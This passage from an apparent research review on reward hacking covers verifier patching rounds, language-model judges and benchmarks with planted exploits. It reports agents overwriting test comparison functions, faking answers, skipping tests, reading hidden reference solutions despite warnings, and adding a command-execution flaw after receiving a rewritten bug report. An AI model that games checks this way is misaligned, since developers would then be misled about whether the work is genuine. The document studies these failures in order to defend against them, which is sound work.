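
In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model remove everything that met it, leaving general remarks in place. When judging the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, so using the newer judge reduced the problem but left most of it.

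Their remedy asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

A separate factor reduces the reward for irrelevant or padded answers, which addresses part of the gap that the May 2026 study found. The system also rewrites vague criteria between training stages. Compared with training on a fixed judge, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The answers improved, but a language model still assigns the three scores, and longer training might reveal ways to inflate all of them.

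### Many rounds of repair

Zeng and colleagues measured the Terminal Bench verifiers at several points during the repairs. The figures are again for Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used only to test the results.

| Rounds after separation | Honest attempts that pass | Successful cheating without the code | Successful cheating with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
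| 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Without the code, the first five rounds reduced successful cheating by 17 percentage points and the next ten by only 1. New exploits may have been replacing old ones, or the weaker model searching for exploits may have run out of ones it could find, since the process ends early on a task when that model fails.

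In one task, exploits moved several times and then apparently stopped. The agent had to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. Once the verifier used its own tests, the attacker disabled the function that compared results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it while the tests were running. The fixer then moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. In later attacks, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, until the verifier checked correctness independently and required every test to finish. Opus 5 then failed to exploit the verifier in all three attempts, even with access to the code. This is weak evidence, because three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

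Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to write plans that score well under simulated regulations, many based on real ones whose loopholes regulators later closed. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing. They continued this process for 100 rounds in five of the simulations.

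Most of the simulations reached their highest scores early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of the later plans scored poorly and used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rule. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed the visible wording but left the mechanism in place. In a separate test across all the simulations based on real regulations, when penalties were multiplied by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but there was little effect on how many of the known loopholes it found.

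These results probably overstate how quickly exploits move in ordinary training. The reward favoured plans that beat the best score so far, the scoring rules never changed, and a language model simulated the consequences. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world harm.

### Why some repairs hold

Other repairs seem to have worked the first time. Raising the novelty threshold got the Pokémon agent to explore. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made its human judges think it had grasped the object. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved that problem. In Thaman's benchmark, four ordinary precautions together removed nearly 88% of exploits with almost no reduction in success by honest means.

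In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders first won by carrying a wall away across an endless playing area. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and adding a penalty for leaving it. But the seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls.

The difference depends partly on the agent's next-best option. A repair is likely to hold if the agent can earn more reward honestly than through the best remaining exploit it can find. Once moving flowers no longer counted as new, the Pokémon agent could find new screens most easily by exploring, which the reward was meant to encourage. In OpenSWE, sessions that did not download a fix averaged 0.05 and those that did averaged 0.58, so closing the version history still left a large incentive to cheat.

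By this account, developers can also make a repair more likely to hold by raising H, for example with easier tasks at the start of training. A repair can still fail later in an unchanged environment if the agent becomes able to find an exploit it previously could not. A fix to the property is safer because it removes many possible values of E at once. Doubling the answer limit for Verma's search agent was not such a fix, and only postponed the collapse under its weighted-sum reward.

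Part of the difference may also come from how long people kept checking after a repair. The accounts of the Pokémon and robot-hand cases end soon after the repair, and Thaman tested finished models that had not trained in the hardened environments. The Avalon-M1 agents, however, kept training after each repair, and auditors kept checking their sessions. Repairs that seemed to hold in the older cases might have failed under the same scrutiny.

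### A measurement that could settle the question

None of these studies combines realistic environments, continued training after every repair and a full count of what the agent did next. An experiment that did so could follow these steps:

1. Train an agent in a fixed set of environments until it finds an exploit, and record the steps.
2. Make two copies of the environment. Patch the specific trick in one and the underlying property in the other, and leave a third copy unrepaired for comparison.
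3. Continue training from the same saved model in all three, with the same amount of computing.
4. When a new exploit appears in a repaired copy, replay its steps in the original environment.
5. Repeat for dozens of rounds, using a trusted evaluation that never affects the reward.

The replay distinguishes two cases that look alike in an audit. If the new exploit also works in the original environment, it existed before the repair, but the agent didn't need it. If it fails there, the repair created it. The unrepaired copy shows how many new exploits the agent would have found without the repair.

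The experiment would estimate m for each kind of repair. If 40 patches were followed by 30 exploits that did not appear in the unrepaired copy, m would be about 0.75, and developers should expect to make four times as many repairs as there were exploits at the start. The amount of training between successive exploits would also be useful to measure, because it should grow if patching converges and stay about the same if patching only moves exploits. Developers who already audit their training runs could publish a rougher estimate by recording, for each repair, whether the agent later found a way around it.

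## Can a harmful combination be told from a good new strategy?

Tests, searches and audits all find combinations of behaviours that score surprisingly well. Some of these are good ideas that nobody had thought of, so developers have to decide whether a combination is an exploit before they can repair it.

Suppose 16 customers contact the support desk about what looks like the same fault. The agent spends 4 actions solving the first ticket, then uses its other 16 actions to close all 16 tickets with the same reply. It earns 32 points whether or not the customers share a fault, more than the 30 it could earn from the open-and-close loop. If they do share one, the agent has helped four times as many people as it could by handling tickets one at a time. If they only described different faults in similar words, it has helped one customer and closed the other 15 tickets without solving them.

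Telling a harmful combination from a good new strategy is the oracle problem mentioned earlier. An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program did the right thing, and a correct one may not exist or may be impractical to use on every test. For ordinary software, a known answer or a written specification often works as the oracle. For a reward, the oracle would have to measure the true reward, and designers who had a practical way to do that would train on it directly.

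An oracle can pass an exploit, which training then keeps rewarding, or reject a good strategy, which the agent then learns to avoid. The earlier support desk repair that rewards closing a ticket only if somebody has worked on it would reject a good strategy here, cutting the agent's reward from 32 points to 2 even if all 16 customers got the help they needed.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised the expert commentators and at first looked like a possible mistake. The program estimated that a human professional would have played it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one, and Go players came to admire the move.

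An auditor looking for unusual behaviour would have flagged Move 37. A detector that compares an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, like the ones Pan and colleagues tried on their traffic and COVID agents, would have flagged it too.

People could accept AlphaGo's surprising move because the rules of Go define winning exactly, and AlphaGo was trained to win. The circling boat in CoastRunners was just as surprising, but its score was only a stand-in for finishing the race. The cases differ in how well the score matched the aim, and nobody can judge that from how strange the behaviour looks.

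### How well language-model judges do

Developers often use a language model as the oracle because it can read thousands of sessions quickly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ProRubric researchers found that two such judges can reach nearly opposite conclusions. They paired answers from an untrained model with answers from the same model after training on a weighted sum. Each judge saw the question and the two anonymous answers, without a rubric. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it chose the same answer both times. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent choices.

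| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

A developer who relied on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would conclude that training had improved the science answers, while one who relied on GPT-5.6-luna would start looking for an exploit. The 90.3% figure makes GPT-5.6-luna's judgements look more decisive than they were, since they showed a clear preference in only 166 of the 300 science pairs.

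Training had made the science answers more complete but less focused, and the researchers attribute the judges' disagreement to how each weighed completeness against length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdict also changed with the marking method. When it marked separate qualities one at a time, including whether an answer avoided repetition and unhelpful material, it scored the trained model 12 to 13 points lower than the untrained one on the same questions.

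Judges can also miss harm in code. Rajan cites an accuracy of 55.4% for judges detecting malicious repairs. The figure comes from *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), in which Trad, Chen and colleagues rewrote bug reports so that a coding agent would fix the bug and also add a security flaw. In one example, the agent repaired an astronomy library but added a function that reads a command from the computer's settings and runs it. Programs often read settings and run commands, but this combination lets an attacker who controls the setting run any command.

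Four judges read the patches along with warnings from code scanners and averaged 55.4% accuracy. Their average rose to 65.9% when they could also read the bug report, and the best judge reached 75.8%. On an older and easier set of attacks, judges without the bug report averaged 74.9%.

Trad and colleagues describe 55.4% as slightly better than a 50-50 chance, which may overstate the result. One scanner caught only 10% to 13% of the malicious patches that passed the tests, and it classified 29% of all patches correctly. This suggests that most of the patches were malicious, and that labelling every patch malicious would have scored above 55.4%.

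These were security flaws planted by an attacker, so the figure does not measure how well judges detect reward hacking. The most common reason for failure, which is still relevant, was that judges with access to all the evidence mistook the harmful code for part of an ordinary repair or feature (359 cases).

Rajan found a similar weakness when a judge decided whether a new test would block a known exploit. Running the tests gave a clear answer on 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and only 31 of those were right. In one run, the judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

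### False alarms

The 23 Avalon-M1 environments that had blocked honest work or hidden results include cases where a limit on output length cut off results, so not all of them involved false accusations. But Zarov and colleagues drew the general lesson that "hardening has false positives". They recommend measuring how new checks affect real sessions, treating warnings during a session as information, and making blocks reversible. For example, if the compiler's files seem to have changed, the environment measures them again before refusing to grade the work.

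False alarms are a bigger problem when exploits are rare. Suppose an audit finds 1,000 surprising sessions, of which 50 are exploits and the rest are good strategies, and a judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The judge flags 45 exploits and 95 good strategies, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If the developers gave every flagged session a score of zero, they would penalise about twice as many good strategies as exploits.

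### Comparing the available oracles

| Oracle | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human criteria kept out of training | Experts' time | Covers only what the experts wrote down, and a judge may misapply it |
| Stronger judge | More computing for each answer | May share the training judge's preferences |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Writing the reference and running both programs | Can make a valid alternative look wrong |
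| Planted exploits | Building the environment | Detects only the planted exploits |

#### Held-out criteria and stronger judges

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria that revealed the damage from rubric training in medicine. To check the model, the ProRubric researchers compared its verdicts with 60,896 labels from physicians. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The model therefore agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another, although it did worse on complex responses (0.45 compared with 0.57).

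Broad criteria, such as the one on relevance and scope that the researchers added to every rubric, are harder to apply. To see what the training judge was responding to, the researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers and recorded how often the judge marked this criterion as unmet.

| Version of the answer | Judged to fail the criterion |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Reworded with the same content | 56.3% |
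| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Extra rubric terms added | 81.7% |

The judge detected padding, but it barely distinguished answers missing their key advice from answers with harmless changes in wording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the original answers and rated 52% of them unwarranted.

A stronger judge is more useful if it also differs from the one used in training. Training on the weighted sum lowered medical appropriateness by 8.2 points according to a judge from the same model family as the training judge, but by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Judges also seem more reliable for ranking models than for giving absolute scores. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained medical model 33.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 54.1, but the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order.

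#### Running the work against a reference

Rajan also compared 873 patches from an open coding agent's training data with reference fixes, using the method described earlier. The agent's developers had selected these patches because they passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
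| Behaved differently on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix by the first reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer, a language model, labelled 91 of the 169 patches harmless, 18 unclear and 60 wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so grading against the reference would have penalised the better answer. A second model labelled 56 of the same 60 patches wrong, along with 32 others. Running the programs showed how they behaved, but a judge still had to decide which differences mattered, and no person checked those decisions.

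The comparison cost only about 5 cents per patch in model fees, but it required a correct solution to each task. It is also better for judging results than methods. Move 37 looks wrong compared with the moves that professionals usually play, but the result of the game is no reason to reject it.

#### Environments with planted exploits

If designers plant an exploit themselves, they can record its use automatically. Roth and colleagues represent each planted exploit as a function

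h(observation, action),

which is 1 if the action triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise. A program called a wrapper sits between the agent and the environment and checks every action.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies this idea to command-line tasks:

1. A script copies the reference solution and the tests into a folder named "admin" that the agent can reach, with a note explaining what the files are for.
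2. Monitoring software records every attempt to read or change those files.
3. When the agent finishes, the environment uses these records to report which planted exploits it used.

The experiment ran five agents on 89 tasks with five levels of warning, making 2,225 runs at a cost of about $2,500. The table shows how often two of the agents used a planted exploit.

| Instruction about exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
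|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Order not to read the admin folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

As the warnings became more specific, the cheating rate fell steadily for every agent except Gemini, which cheated more often with the general warning than with no warning. Every recorded exploit was a real attempt to use the files, but an agent could also cheat without touching them, so the true rates may be higher.

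The tests in ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, contradict the written task, so an agent can pass them only by violating its instructions. Rajan also lists Countdown-Code, a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges in training, as an environment where researchers know in advance what counts as hacking.

Results from one such environment may not predict behaviour in another. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench also tested four of its models on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least often of the four there but most often when it could read the admin folder.

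Developers could also use these environments to test a judge by comparing its verdicts with the recorded exploits and counting misses and false alarms. But a judge that detects a stolen answer file may miss a harmful combination of ordinary steps. To record such combinations automatically, the wrapper would have to store earlier actions, because h checks only the current one.

### What this means for each approach

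Systematic testing can use the most careful oracle, because a covering array has few enough tests for experts to investigate each disagreement, for instance by asking the 16 customers whether their problem went away. The testers also know which behaviours each test combines.

Even a good judge may not be enough when the search uses an optimiser, because the optimiser can keep trying until it finds the judge's mistakes. If a judge misses 5% of exploits at random and the optimiser tries 50 unrelated ones, there is a 92% chance that the judge misses at least one. Anyone running such a search therefore needs a separate check that the optimiser has not trained against, such as running the program on new inputs.

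Designers who change how rewards combine don't have to judge strategies one at a time, but they must decide in advance which kinds of combination to reward. Potential-based shaping carries little risk of favouring a worse strategy over a good new one, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An all-must-hold rule can favour the worse strategy, because an answer that sensibly leaves out an irrelevant item still fails the whole group.

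Auditors have to decide while training continues, but they can leave a doubtful session out of training until somebody has checked it. This avoids the false zeros that Zarov and colleagues warned about. Leaving out too many sessions would slow learning and could remove the strategies that make the agent better than its designers expected.

### When people disagree about the aim

Better evidence cannot settle every case. In the science comparisons, a student might want the longer, more complete answer while a specialist wants the shorter one. Adding a third judge would not show which reader the designers should serve.

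Planted exploits have the same problem. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, the note in the admin folder describes the files but doesn't forbid the agent from reading them. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 found the reference solution and matched its own program to it. The model disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. The environment counts this as reward hacking, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what the agent can do unaided. A customer who only wanted a working program might call it good use of the available material.

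Designers can settle such a dispute by choosing an aim and writing it down, but even a clear rule can leave room for argument. In another run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the admin folder. After running the scripts there, it questioned whether the order also covered running them.

At the support desk, the company could ask all 16 customers whether the shared reply solved their problem. It would still have to decide whether to count a customer as helped if the reply worked but the customer had wanted to talk to a person.
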